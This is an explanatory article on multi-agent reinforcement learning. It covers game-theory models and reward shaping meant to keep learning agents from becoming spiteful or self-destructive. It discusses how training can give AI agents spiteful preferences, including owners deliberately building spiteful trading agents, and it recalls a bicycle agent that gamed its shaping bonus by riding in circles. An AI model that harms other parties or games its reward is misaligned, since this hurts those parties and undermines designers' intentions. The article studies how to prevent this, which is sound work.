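# Reward shaping to prevent spiteful or self-destructive behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning

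## Games, learning agents and reward shaping

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program, called an agent, takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train in the same environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Such agents sometimes learn spite, which means harming another agent even though this lowers their own reward, and sometimes they ruin outcomes that would bring all of them higher rewards. One way to counter both is reward shaping, which means adding a term to the reward during training. Few experiments target spite directly, and most of the evidence comes from related work on cooperation, aggression, retaliation and self-sabotage.

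### Markov games

The usual model of several agents in one environment is the Markov game, or stochastic game. In their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) define it by a set of agents; a set of environment states, with a rule for picking the starting one; a set of actions and a reward function for each agent; and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state.

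At each step of the game, all agents observe the current state s and simultaneously choose actions, which together form the joint action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and each agent i receives its own reward, Rᵢ(s, a, s′). Because that reward depends on the joint action, an agent can play well and still lose because of another agent's action. The next state depends only on the current state and the joint action, which is why the game is called "Markov".

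*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses a version of Cleanup, a standard test game, in which agents walk a grid of 20 by 25 cells and receive a reward of 1 for every apple they collect. Apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, and cleaning earns no reward. Each agent sees a window of 15 by 15 cells around itself, so it acts on partial observations of the state. Every agent also has a "Punish" action, which takes 1 from its user's reward and 50 from its target's. Harvest, a companion game, has the same action with the same penalties, and its apples vanish for good if the agents pick too many. The two games therefore let agents hurt others at little loss to themselves and destroy a resource they all share.

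Whether spite is possible depends on how the agents' rewards are related. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts multi-agent problems into cooperative ones, where all agents share one reward, competitive ones, where the rewards sum to zero, and mixed-motive ones, where each agent has its own reward and interests partly overlap. In a cooperative game, no agent can lower another's reward without lowering its own by the same amount. In a two-agent competitive game, any loss to one agent is a gain to the other, so harming the other agent never leaves an agent worse off overall. In a mixed-motive game, an agent can give up a little of its own reward to cause another a large loss, and most of the trouble arises in these games. Here, "opponent" means any other agent in the game, whether or not its interests conflict with the first agent's; Du and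 colleagues use the word only for zero-sum games and say "co-player" elsewhere.

### Policies, returns and learning

An agent's policy, πᵢ, is its rule for acting: a probability for each available action, given what the agent has observed so far. Training aims to raise the discounted return, the sum of the agent's rewards with later ones scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

uᵢ = rᵢ(0) + γ·rᵢ(1) + γ²·rᵢ(2) + …

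With γ = 0.99, an apple eaten a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 as much as one eaten now. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the game ends at each step. The discount matters for harm because retaliation comes late, and an agent with a low γ gives it little weight when deciding whether to attack.

The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations, actions and rewards, and ignores the fact that other agents exist. In independent Q-learning, for instance, the agent keeps an estimate Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) of the return it can expect from each action in each state. After every step it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it has just experienced:

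Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + α [rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, ·) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)]

Most of the time it picks the action with the highest estimate, and now and then it picks at random in order to explore.

The weakness of this scheme is that the opponents are learning too. Their policies are part of each agent's environment, so that environment keeps changing, and most of the usual guarantees for a single agent learning in a fixed environment no longer hold. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the known convergence proofs for multi-agent learning cover only restricted kinds of game. The estimates also fail to separate the effects of an agent's own actions from the effects of other agents' actions. If a neighbour punishes an agent while it is cleaning the river, the agent will lower its estimate of the value of cleaning, although cleaning did not cause the loss of 50.

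Self-play is the usual way to provide an agent with training partners, and the term has two meanings. In algorithm self-play, all agents use the same learning algorithm but may end up with different policies. In policy self-play, a single policy plays every side. This can be much faster because the policy learns from every player's experience, but it requires the players to have symmetrical roles. The agent also encounters only its own behaviour, or in some schemes that of its earlier versions.

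### Nash equilibrium

A best response is a policy that earns an agent the highest expected return against the given policies of its opponents. In a Nash equilibrium every agent's policy is a best response to the rest. Writing Uᵢ for agent i's expected return and π₋ᵢ for everyone else's policies, the condition is

Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′

In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. For Markov games, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) requires this to hold from every starting state. In an approximate equilibrium, an agent can gain at most a small amount ε by changing its strategy alone. This version is useful in practice because an exact equilibrium can take too much computation to find.

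The definition of an equilibrium does not require the outcome to be good for any player. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 each, and two who both go for a hare get 2 each. If only one goes for the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3 for a hare. Both matching outcomes are equilibria. Early in training, when the agents act almost at random, going for the stag earns about 2 on average and going for a hare about 2.5, so independent Q-learners can easily settle on the hare. Neither agent has destroyed anything, but each earns half of what it could have, and neither can do better by switching alone.

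### The harm game

A two-player game with a single state is enough to isolate the puzzle of spite. Each player starts with 4 points and may give up 1 to destroy 3 of the other player's points. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Opponent leaves alone | Opponent harms |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave alone** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Harm** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the opponent leaves the player alone, the player gets 4 for doing the same and 3 for harming. If the opponent harms, the player gets 1 for leaving the opponent alone and 0 for harming. If the player is unsure and expects harm with probability q, the expected payoffs are 4 − 3q for leaving the opponent alone and 3 − 3q for harming, so the gap is still 1. A selfish agent, whose reward is only its own payoff, therefore does better to leave the opponent alone whatever the opponent does, and mutual peace is the only Nash equilibrium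 of a single round. The victim's loss of 3 is not part of the harmer's payoff. When agents harm each other in a game like this, something beyond the payoffs of the round must explain it.

Selfishness is enough to keep players from harming each other in the harm game, but it leads them to do so in the prisoner's dilemma. In the textbook's version of the dilemma, a player who defects gets 0 instead of −1 against a cooperator and −3 instead of −5 against a defector, so hurting the other player also raises the defector's own payoff.

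Learning agents should reach that peaceful outcome without help. Albrecht and colleagues report that Wunder, Littman and Babes analysed an idealised form of independent Q-learning, with infinitely small learning steps, in games with two players and two actions. In the harm game, at least one player has an action that is always better, and no other outcome is better for both players than the equilibrium. The idealised learners converge to the equilibrium in games of this kind. In the prisoner's dilemma they converge only under certain conditions, and they can behave chaotically while earning more on average than they would at the equilibrium. Real learners take finite steps and see noisy results, so the analysis is only a baseline for what selfish training should produce.

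The conclusion is weaker when the same players meet repeatedly, because a policy can then depend on what happened earlier, which makes threats possible. The folk theorems of game theory show, roughly, that sufficiently patient agents can sustain in equilibrium any achievable set of returns that gives each agent at least the level to which its opponents could hold it down. In the harm game that level is 1 per round, the payoff of a player who leaves the other alone while under constant attack. Two players could, for example, harm each other in alternating rounds, which gives each an average of 2 per round, and both threaten to attack forever if the other skips a turn. Skipping would gain a player 1 in that round but lose it about 1 in each later round. A patient player will therefore not skip, and the two keep harming each other when they could have had 4 each per round. The arrangement is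 contrived, but it is an equilibrium among selfish agents on the original reward.

### Reward shaping

A designer who dislikes what the agents learn can change what they learn from. For agent i the shaped reward is

Rᵢ′(s, a, s′) = Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + Fᵢ(s, a, s′)

where Rᵢ is the original reward, the one the environment gives, and Fᵢ is the designer's added term. Under this scheme, as Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes it, the agent trains on the sum but the designer still evaluates it on R alone. Usage varies at the edges. Bahrpeyma reserves "reward shaping" for addition and treats the outright replacement of R as a different mechanism, while Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, apply the term to both. Keeping the original reward as a separate quantity has a practical benefit in the case of spite: one can check afterwards whether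 the added term left the agents better or worse off by the measure they started with.

Designers add such terms for two purposes, the older of which is to speed up learning. When reward is rare, as when a robot scores only after it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in place, small rewards for the intermediate steps give the learner earlier feedback. The designer wants the same final behaviour sooner, so any change in that behaviour is a defect. Bahrpeyma recalls the well-known case of a bicycle-riding agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in the 1990s with extra reward for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly without reaching the goal. When speed is the only aim, the natural choice is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* and which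 leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged.

The other purpose of reward shaping is to change what the agents learn, and this includes preventing spite. Sometimes the designer only needs to move the agents from one equilibrium to another. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) studies agents that act for human owners in an energy market. In a scenario with four appliances, the game has two Nash equilibria, one of which coincides with the best outcome for the population, but agents that learn separately tend to end up in the other. The added term is a bonus that an agent earns only if, among other conditions, its own cost and the population's cost are both below average. The bonus leaves the pure-strategy equilibria unchanged, but it can help learners reach the better one in settings where they otherwise would not.

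A more drastic change gives agents a stake in each other's rewards. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and passes the rest to the others, so Fᵢ is what it receives minus what it gives away. The paper measures the largest s at which all agents still prefer to cooperate. A higher value means a milder dilemma, because agents need to give away less of their reward. At s = 1/n, with n agents, each agent in effect maximises the group's total reward.

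Designers can discourage harmful behaviour by adding three kinds of term to an agent's reward. An act penalty, p, is a deduction each time the agent takes a harmful action. In Cleanup, p = 9 would increase an agent's loss from using Punish from 1 to 10. An outcome penalty, P, is a deduction when a destructive joint result occurs, whoever caused it, such as a deduction for every agent in Harvest when the apples run out. An other-payoff weight, w, adds w times another agent's payoff to the agent's own reward, which makes the agent prosocial if w is positive and spiteful if it is negative.

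## What counts as spiteful and self-destructive behaviour

A player in the harm game who gives up 1 point to destroy 3 of the other player's looks spiteful, but researchers use the word in at least three ways. Biologists define spite by the losses it causes, some AI researchers define it by the agent's motives, and a recent paper on auctions defines it by what agents do when harming others loses them nothing. The definition matters for reward shaping because a penalty can stop an agent from giving up points to hurt others without reducing its motivation to hurt them.

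### Three definitions

Biologists define spite by its effects on the two parties. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, set out a scheme that goes back to the biologist W. D. Hamilton:

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

Gains and losses here are changes in the number of offspring that survive to adulthood. West and colleagues count them over a lifetime and in absolute terms, so an actor that loses a little while its neighbours lose a lot still counts as having lost. For a learning agent, the nearest equivalent is the return on the original reward. Biologists don't all define spite the same way, though. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* separates "strong" spite, which lowers the actor's own fitness, from "weak"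 spite, which raises it and would count as selfishness in Hamilton's table.

Under the motivational definition, an agent can be spiteful whether or not it loses anything by harming others. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if it has an intrinsic wish, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what other agents want, meaning that it values the harm for its own sake. The wish can take several forms. Generalised spite, which they think is rare in humans, is aimed at other agents in general. Vengefulness, which is very common, is aimed at agents that seem to have done wrong or broken a norm. Group-specific spite is aimed at members of a particular group. Because the wish may arise only under some conditions, an agent that has played peacefully through thousands of games can still be spiteful if it would value hurting anyone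 who wronged it. They focus on motives because they expect an agent's preferences to last longer than other features of its policy.

On the third definition, harm is only a tie-breaker. Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, study bidders who put their own payoff first and hurt others only when doing so costs them nothing. Their solution concept is the spite-free Nash equilibrium, a profile of actions b from which no agent i can switch alone, producing b′, in either of these ways:

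- it raises its own payoff: uᵢ(b′) > uᵢ(b)
- it keeps its own payoff, uᵢ(b′) = uᵢ(b), while no other agent gains and at least one loses

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching strategy. A spite-free equilibrium also requires that no player can switch to a strategy that hurts another player without lowering its own payoff. Take a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The item is worth 10 to one bidder and 6 to the other, and both bid honestly, so the winner pays 6 and gains 4. If the loser bid 9 instead, it would still lose and pay nothing, but the winner's gain would fall to 1. Honest bidding is therefore a Nash equilibrium here but not a spite-free one.

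Older auction models, which Aradhye and colleagues review, have each bidder maximise a weighted difference between its own profit and its rivals'. This amounts to a negative other-payoff weight w, so a bidder will give up some of its own profit to reduce its rivals' if the loss is small enough. The bidders in the 2025 paper never give up profit to harm their rivals.

### The definitions applied to the harm game

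In the standard setup, a player loses one point by harming another, and the definitions differ on whether this is spite. It is spite in the biological sense if nothing later makes up for the lost point. Whether it is spite in the motivational sense depends on why the player did it. A player that harms others only to break ties between actions with equal reward for itself would not do it, because it would lose a point.

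| Behaviour | By costs | By motive | By tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 to destroy 3 | Spite | Spite if the player values the harm itself | Does not occur |
| Destroys 3 for free | Not spite, since it costs nothing | Spite if the player values the harm itself | Spite |
| Wants the other to lose, but finds 1 too dear | Not spite, since nobody is harmed | Spite | Harmless at this price |

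Now suppose that harming the other player doesn't change a player's own payoff. All four outcomes are then Nash equilibria, but only mutual harm is spite-free in the technical sense. At every other outcome, some player could switch to harming and reduce the other's payoff by 3 without reducing its own. The name is easy to misread, because a spite-free equilibrium is one where no player can do more harm without lowering its own payoff, and this may be because every player is already doing harm.

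Here, "spite" on its own means the behaviour, and "spiteful preference" means that the agent values the harm for its own sake. Whether an act counts as spite depends on when the agent's loss is measured. If it is measured over the whole game, selfish agents at a Nash equilibrium never commit spite, because none of them could do better by changing its strategy alone. Even the players who take turns to harm each other are only avoiding larger losses later. A name for equilibria in which harm is routine is still useful, so a "spiteful equilibrium" is defined as a Nash equilibrium in which at least one agent regularly gives up immediate reward to harm another. Whether the agent later recovers that reward shows whether the behaviour comes from the incentives or from the agent's preferences.

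### Aggression that pays

Many acts that look spiteful are selfish once later gains are included. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) model animals that harm rivals, which reduces the competition that the animals or their offspring face. They call this gain the feedback benefit and count it as part of the act's effect on the actor.

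The same act can be selfish in a small group and spiteful in a larger one. Suppose we change the harm game so that the 3 points a player takes from its victim go into a pool, which all N agents share equally. The harmer gives up 1 point and recovers 3/N. With two agents, it recovers 1.5 points and gains 0.5 overall, but with five it recovers 0.6 and loses 0.4.

Biologists mistook "super-territories" for spite when earlier models suggested that animals might hold more land than they need in order to shut others out. Patel and colleagues reworked the model and found the same equilibrium territory size, 1/(aN), where a is the fertility cost of each extra unit of land and N is the population. But they also found that the holder's own fitness always increased as territories grew towards that size. The earlier biologists had counted the cost of holding the land but left out the benefit to the holder.

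If an agent removes a rival from a resource and then collects the resource itself, its behaviour is selfish when judged by its effects. The agent could act this way without a spiteful preference, though it might have one. A tester can find out by taking the resource away and seeing whether the attacks continue. This test is worth running in Gathering, a game in which agents compete for apples and can temporarily knock one another out.

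Exploitation is even further from spite, because a defector in the prisoner's dilemma would be just as well off if the other player lost nothing. The aggressor, by contrast, needs its rival out of the way, but only while there is something to collect.

### Envy, fairness and the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who rejects 4 out of 20 gives up 4 and makes the proposer lose 16, a sacrifice of 0.25 per unit of harm, which is slightly less than in the harm game. Rejection might benefit the responder if it taught the proposer to offer more next time, but, as *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* points out, this reasoning fails when the two are unlikely to meet again. A one-off rejection is therefore spiteful in its effects. A tie-breaking responder would accept the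 4 and reject only an offer of nothing.

The motive for rejecting an offer is harder to establish. A fair-minded responder may reject to uphold a norm, an envious one because they hate being behind, and a spiteful one because they want the proposer to lose. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, tried to distinguish these motives by having participants also play a dictator game, where one player divides the money and the other has no say. Someone who cares about fairness should split equally as dictator. Someone who is only selfish should keep everything as dictator but accept any positive offer as responder. A player who keeps everything as dictator and rejects unequal offers as responder fits neither description.

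The researchers ran the games with 754 adults from one city and 623 university students, using €20 in each game. Most people who rejected every unequal offer had behaved fairly as dictators themselves. Of this group, 70% of the adults and 72% of the students had split the money equally, while 17% and 15% had kept everything.

The share of people classed as spiteful depends on the second game used to classify them. In *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, 263 participants rejected at least one unfair offer, and 144 of them also paid to punish unfairness in a third-party punishment game. The study labels the other 119, or 45%, spiteful punishers. That label seems too broad, because someone who won't pay to punish on a stranger's behalf may care less about strangers without wanting anyone to suffer.

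Even the stricter test cannot distinguish envy from a spiteful preference, since both would lead a responder to keep everything and reject unequal offers. The harm game is better at separating them because both players start with 4. A player who only dislikes being behind has no reason to attack, but one who wants to be as far ahead as possible does, since harming the other player turns a tie into a lead of 3 to 1. No choice between payoffs can distinguish this second player from one with w = −1, because the reward with w = −1 is the player's own payoff minus the other's.

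### Punishment and unused threats

Deterrent punishment is harm done to a wrongdoer because it changes behaviour. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) uses two animal experiments to illustrate how this differs from spite. Chimpanzees were most likely to remove a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen from them, which looks like punishment. Capuchins were equally likely to do this to any partner with more food, regardless of how the partner got it, which Watson and colleagues interpret as spite.

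Spite is hard to distinguish from deterrence in humans, because people can keep punishing after it stops serving a purpose. Macé and colleagues cite a review of research on revenge in which people retaliate even when they know they will never meet the offender again, and fit the severity of punishment more to the offence than to its deterrent effect. Harm in a final round is therefore evidence against calculated deterrence, but it may come from a rule that made sense in earlier rounds.

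Threats that never have to be carried out are harder still to classify. A grim-trigger player in the repeated harm game leaves the other alone until it is attacked once, then attacks in every round after that. Two such players never attack each other, so neither commits spite, and each earns 4 per round. This is also a spite-free equilibrium, because any attack would leave the attacker worse off. But one player may hold the threat as a calculated deterrent and the other because it would value the revenge, and their records would be identical.

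If the threat were triggered, each player would earn 0 per round against an opponent that keeps attacking, but 1 by leaving that opponent alone, so a selfish player would stop attacking. As Macé and colleagues note, training that settles into the peaceful pattern never triggers the punishment and so does not select against excessive harshness. A tester has to provoke the punishment, for instance with an opponent that attacks once and then stops. A designer may well want to keep some punishment, so finding that an agent retaliates does not settle what to do about it.

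### Self-destruction with and without a victim

Behaviour is self-destructive when it leaves an agent worse off, by its own original reward, than an available alternative. This includes spite if the agent never recovers the reward it gives up to harm another. The bicycle-riding agent that circled for its bonus hurt only itself. Taken literally, the definition also covers altruism, since an agent that gives points away ends up with fewer. A designer should therefore check how an agent's behaviour affects others before penalising it for its losses.

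The impunity game distinguishes agents that harm themselves to hurt others from agents that simply harm themselves. It works like the ultimatum game, except that a proposer whose offer is rejected keeps its own share, so rejecting an offer hurts only the responder. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, compared the two games and found that rejections fell to a minimum when the proposer kept its share regardless. Participants gave up money mainly when doing so also cost the proposer money. An agent that kept rejecting offers in the impunity game would have a different fault, which a positive weight on the other player's payoff could not correct, because the proposer's payoff is the same whatever the responder does.

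Some acts fall between spite and self-destruction because they hurt others but hurt the actor more. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* puts acts in a separate class if they harm the actor more than they help or harm the recipient. Giving up 3 units of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 1 would belong in this class.

Agents can also ruin themselves jointly when none of them has a better option alone. In Harvest, an agent that spares the last apples may only leave them for its neighbours, so picking them can be its best response, even though all the agents would do better if they all held back. Because the agents can only do better by acting together in such cases, designers penalise outcomes as well as acts.

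### Measuring spite from actions

An observer can estimate how much an agent will give up to harm another from its actions alone. If an agent places weight w on the other agent's payoff, an act that lowers its own payoff by c and the other's by h changes its reward by −c − w·h, so it does harm only if w is below −c/h. In the harm game this threshold is −1/3. An agent that gives up 1 to destroy 3 but refuses to give up 1 to destroy 2 must have a w between −1/2 and −1/3. This estimate holds only if the agent has no other reason to do harm, and most of the effort in experiments on people goes into removing other reasons.

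Watson and colleagues ran such a test with the same ratio as the harm game. They told 346 online participants that they could raise or lower a stranger's score by 3 points for every point they spent. Each participant made one anonymous decision, with no chance of a reply from the stranger, who did not exist. Only 8.38% spent points to lower the score, while 66.47% spent points to raise it and the rest did nothing.

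Most other evidence comes from the joy-of-destruction game, which Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, review. Two anonymous players each decide whether to destroy some of the other's money, with no material gain from doing so. Jeon and Mago write the possible motives as terms in a player's utility. In simplified notation:

utility = own payoff + comparison + k₁·d + k₂·D·d + k₃·d

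Here d is 1 if the player destroys and 0 if not, and D is the damage. The comparison term covers envy and dislike of inequality. The number k₁ is the pleasure of the act itself, k₂ is the pleasure per unit of damage, and k₃ is the urge to hit back, which depends on what the other player has done or seems about to do. Only k₂ is a weight on the other player's payoff, with its sign reversed. A player driven by k₁ would destroy just as readily if the damage were tiny.

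Endowments that are equal in expectation are meant to remove the comparison term. In Abbink and Sadrieh's original 2009 experiment, destruction was also free, so strictly it tested for the tie-breaking kind of spite. Players destroyed in 8.5% of cases when the victim could see who was responsible, and in nearly 40% when a random draw could also have caused the loss. In a later one-round version, players paid 1 for every 5 they destroyed, and the rates were still 10% and 25.8%, respectively.

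Fear may explain much of this behaviour. In the one-round version, 56.3% of those who destroyed under cover of the random draw expected the other player to do the same to them. Jeon and Mago also describe a "first-strike" game in which a player can pay to disable the other for good. Destruction reached 77.8% when both players had this option and zero when only one did. Other experiments with one-sided destruction found rates of 4%, about 11% and 15.5%. A test of trained agents in which both sides can attack will therefore measure pre-emption as well as spite.

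The rates for humans also depend heavily on what other options people have. Watson and colleagues suspect that earlier studies overstated spite because destruction was free, because participants could only destroy or do nothing, and because journals prefer positive results. The last suspicion looks weak, since Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found no sign that publication favoured high rates of destruction. On average, people chose to destroy in about 30% of cases, though this figure covers several kinds of game and motives such as envy and revenge. In the joy-of-destruction and similar games, destruction was less frequent when it cost something. The concern about limited options is unresolved, but it has some support from an experiment in Jeon and Mago's review, in which giving players something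 else to do significantly reduced destruction.

Behaviour that looks spiteful may also be a mistake. Of the 16 spiteful participants in Watson's experiment who answered a question about what they had done, only 9 correctly said that they had lowered the score. The others may have been confused or ashamed. Karakostas and colleagues excluded second-price auctions from their analysis because a losing bidder who bids too high may want to hurt the winner or may misunderstand the rules. Spite can also result from a false belief. In *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict*, it arises when an actor perceives, perhaps wrongly, a sufficiently negative stake in the other's welfare.

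Learning agents can also do harm by accident because they explore. If an agent has one harmful and one harmless action and picks at random in a tenth of its rounds, it will do harm by chance in 5% of all rounds, which is not far below the rate Watson and colleagues found in people. A tester can switch exploration off and then increase the reward the agent must give up to do harm. An agent that values the harm should then do it less often, while one that acts at random will do it at the same rate.

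## How training can produce spite

Selfish learners in the harm game should end up leaving each other alone. If an agent keeps attacking after a tester has switched off its exploration, its training must have made attacking worthwhile. Macé and colleagues propose four explanations: designers select agents by relative performance, spite benefits agents by making opponents back down, agents copy vengeful humans, or agents generalise badly from what they learned. Evolutionary models add another, based on which agents meet each other. Simple arithmetic supports the relative-performance explanation, and the intimidation explanation is also sound if opponents can identify an agent's goals. Imitation and bad generalisation are still conjectures.

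### Selection on relative performance

Suppose a designer rewards each player in the harm game for its own payoff minus the other's, which is an other-payoff weight of w = −1. The row player's reward is then:

| | Opponent leaves alone | Opponent harms |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave alone** | 0 | −2 |
| **Harm** | 2 | 0 |

Harming now raises the player's reward by 2 whatever the opponent does, because the player loses 1 point and the opponent loses 3. Mutual harm becomes the only equilibrium, and each player ends up with 0 points of original reward instead of 4. The relative reward is 0 under both mutual peace and mutual harm, so a designer who watched only this number during training could not tell agents that had kept all their points from agents that had lost them all.

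Tournaments have a similar effect. If the designer keeps the highest-scoring agent, as in Macé and colleagues' example, an agent can improve its chances of being kept by lowering its rivals' scores, even if the rivals never react. This behaviour matches what economists call competitive preferences, described in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) as striving for the highest payoff in one's group.

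In a small pool of agents, selection can favour spite even when the designer ranks agents by their own scores and never compares payoffs within a match. Suppose N agents play the harm game only against one another, and the designer copies the one with the highest average score. With three agents, one of which always harms, the harmer averages 3. Each peaceful agent gets 4 against the other peaceful one and 1 against the harmer, an average of 2.5, so the designer copies the harmer. With five agents, one of them a harmer, the harmer still averages 3 but the peaceful ones average 3.25. In general, a harmer's average minus a peaceful agent's is (4 − N)/(N − 1), however many harmers there are. Harmers therefore score higher in pools of two or three, tie in a pool of four and score lower in larger pools.

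This mechanism requires some comparison between agents, so it gives an independent learner that trains only on its own payoff no incentive to be spiteful, however many rivals it has.

### Spite as a commitment device

An agent that is visibly willing to take losses to hurt others may get better treatment from them. Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach, in which preferences determine how agents play but actual payoffs determine which preferences spread. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) assume that agents with higher actual payoffs become more common, perhaps because others imitate them. The equivalent in reinforcement learning would be to train agents on different shaped rewards and keep the ones that score highest on the original reward.

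The harm game can't show this effect in a single round. A selfish opponent does best to leave the player alone whatever the player wants, so a spiteful preference gains nothing from it and costs 1 point. The effect needs a game in which one player's best action depends on what it expects the other to do. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, use a standard one, in which each player i chooses a number aᵢ and receives

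uᵢ = aᵢ(m + κaⱼ − aᵢ)

With m = 12 and κ = −1, this describes two firms that sell the same product and have no production costs. Each firm chooses its output, and the price is 12 minus the total. The more one firm produces, the less the other gains from producing more, so the two outputs are strategic substitutes. A firm that puts weight w on its rival's payoff does best by producing

aᵢ = 6 − (1 + w)aⱼ/2

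If both firms know each other's weights, they settle at the outputs where each is responding optimally to the other:

| Weights (w) | Outputs | Actual payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| −1/3 and 0 | 4.8 and 3.6 | 17.28 and 12.96 |
| −1/3 and −1/3 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 13.5 and 13.5 |

A spiteful firm produces more than a selfish one because it values the damage that a low price does to its rival. A selfish rival that knows this cuts its output, and the spiteful firm earns a profit of 17.28 instead of 16. The spiteful preference therefore produces behaviour that is selfish when judged by its effects.

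That advantage lets spite spread until both firms have it, and each then earns less than it would if both were selfish. Neither gains by becoming selfish again, since a selfish firm earns only 12.96 against a spiteful one. Becoming more spiteful doesn't help either, because a firm with w = −1/2 would earn about 13.39 against a rival with w = −1/3. DiGiovanni and colleagues credit Possajennikov with showing in 2000 that the stable weight in this game is κ/(2 − κ), which is −1/3 here. If κ were +1/2, each player's action would help the other, the stable weight would be +1/3, and selection would favour altruism. In *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, Possajennikov finds that spite is stable for a large set of parameters when payoffs are quadratic, as they are here.

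Heifetz and colleagues explain why such distortions are so common. A selfish player is already at the top of its payoff curve, where the curve is flat, so a slight change in its behaviour barely reduces its payoff directly. The rival's response usually has a larger effect. In the example, a firm with w = −0.1 loses 0.04 if its rival's output stays at 4, but gains 0.48 if the rival knows about the preference and adjusts. They prove that some degree of distortion benefits a player in almost every game with continuous actions and for almost every family of distortions. The helpful distortion may be spite or altruism. Typically, if a little of one helps a player, a little of the other hurts it.

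The same result also means that in almost every such game, a player can gain by delegating to an agent whose preferences differ from its own. The owner of a trading or bidding agent might therefore deliberately give it a negative w to earn more money.

### Hidden preferences and secret handshakes

The advantage disappears if the rival can't detect the preference. Suppose a firm with w = −1/3 faces a rival that takes it for a selfish firm and produces 4. The spiteful firm produces 4.67, which lowers its own profit from 16 to 15.56 and the rival's from 16 to 13.33. This is spite in the ordinary sense, because the firm gives up profit to hurt its rival, and selection on actual payoffs would remove the preference. Possajennikov finds that only selfish preferences are stable when players have incomplete information. Similarly, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) find in *Evolution of Preferences*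 that when preferences are unobservable, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the actual payoffs.

Partial observation is harder to assess. Dekel and colleagues found that equilibria that were stable when preferences were hidden could break down if players had even a small chance of seeing an opponent's preferences perfectly. Pardo (2017) replied in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that if signals about an opponent's preferences contain almost no information, every strict equilibrium (one in which any player who switches alone does worse) remains stable, no matter how often players receive them. Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which players observe preferences with some noise and the population still does not become purely selfish.

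Learning agents may not need access to one another's reward functions. A selfish agent that trains for long enough against an opponent that keeps producing 4.8 can learn to produce 3.6 without any information about why the opponent does so. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend the assumption that players know one another's preferences on similar grounds, citing results in which repeated play leads players to accurate beliefs about one another under certain conditions. They also acknowledge that players often have reason to mislead. An agent that meets a new opponent only once, after training has ended, cannot benefit from a reputation.

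Spite can also be unstable when players fully observe each other's preferences. Dekel and colleagues allowed every possible preference, not just a weight on the other's payoff, and found that only efficient outcomes can be stable in this case. This is because of a strategy known as the secret handshake. In the example with two firms, a newcomer could produce 4.5 against spiteful firms and earn 13.5, as they do, but produce only 3 against another newcomer, so that both earn 18. Newcomers would never do worse than the spiteful firms and would do better whenever they met one another, so they would spread. Whether spite survives therefore depends on which strategies are available for selection to act on.

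### The cost of complicated strategies

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the secret handshake may be too complicated to evolve. A newcomer has to recognise its own kind and play differently with everyone else, and if that takes extra cognitive effort, the effort may outweigh the benefit.

But spite may be unstable by the same argument. A player with a weight w has to work out the best response to each opponent, whereas a simpler player can always produce a fixed amount. Against spiteful firms, a firm that always produces 4.5 earns the same 13.5 without calculating anything. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if calculating a best response carries any penalty, however small, the only stable strategy in a single game of this kind is to play the selfish equilibrium action every time, which in the example means producing 4.

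Spite can return when agents play many games. To adapt, a player with fixed actions needs to learn a separate action for each game, while a player with a weight w can use the same w in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated this with ten players over 30 rounds. In each round, every player usually switched to the best response to a randomly chosen opponent, and occasionally to a random strategy. The players split their time between two versions of the game above and received a small penalty for each distinct action or weight they used.

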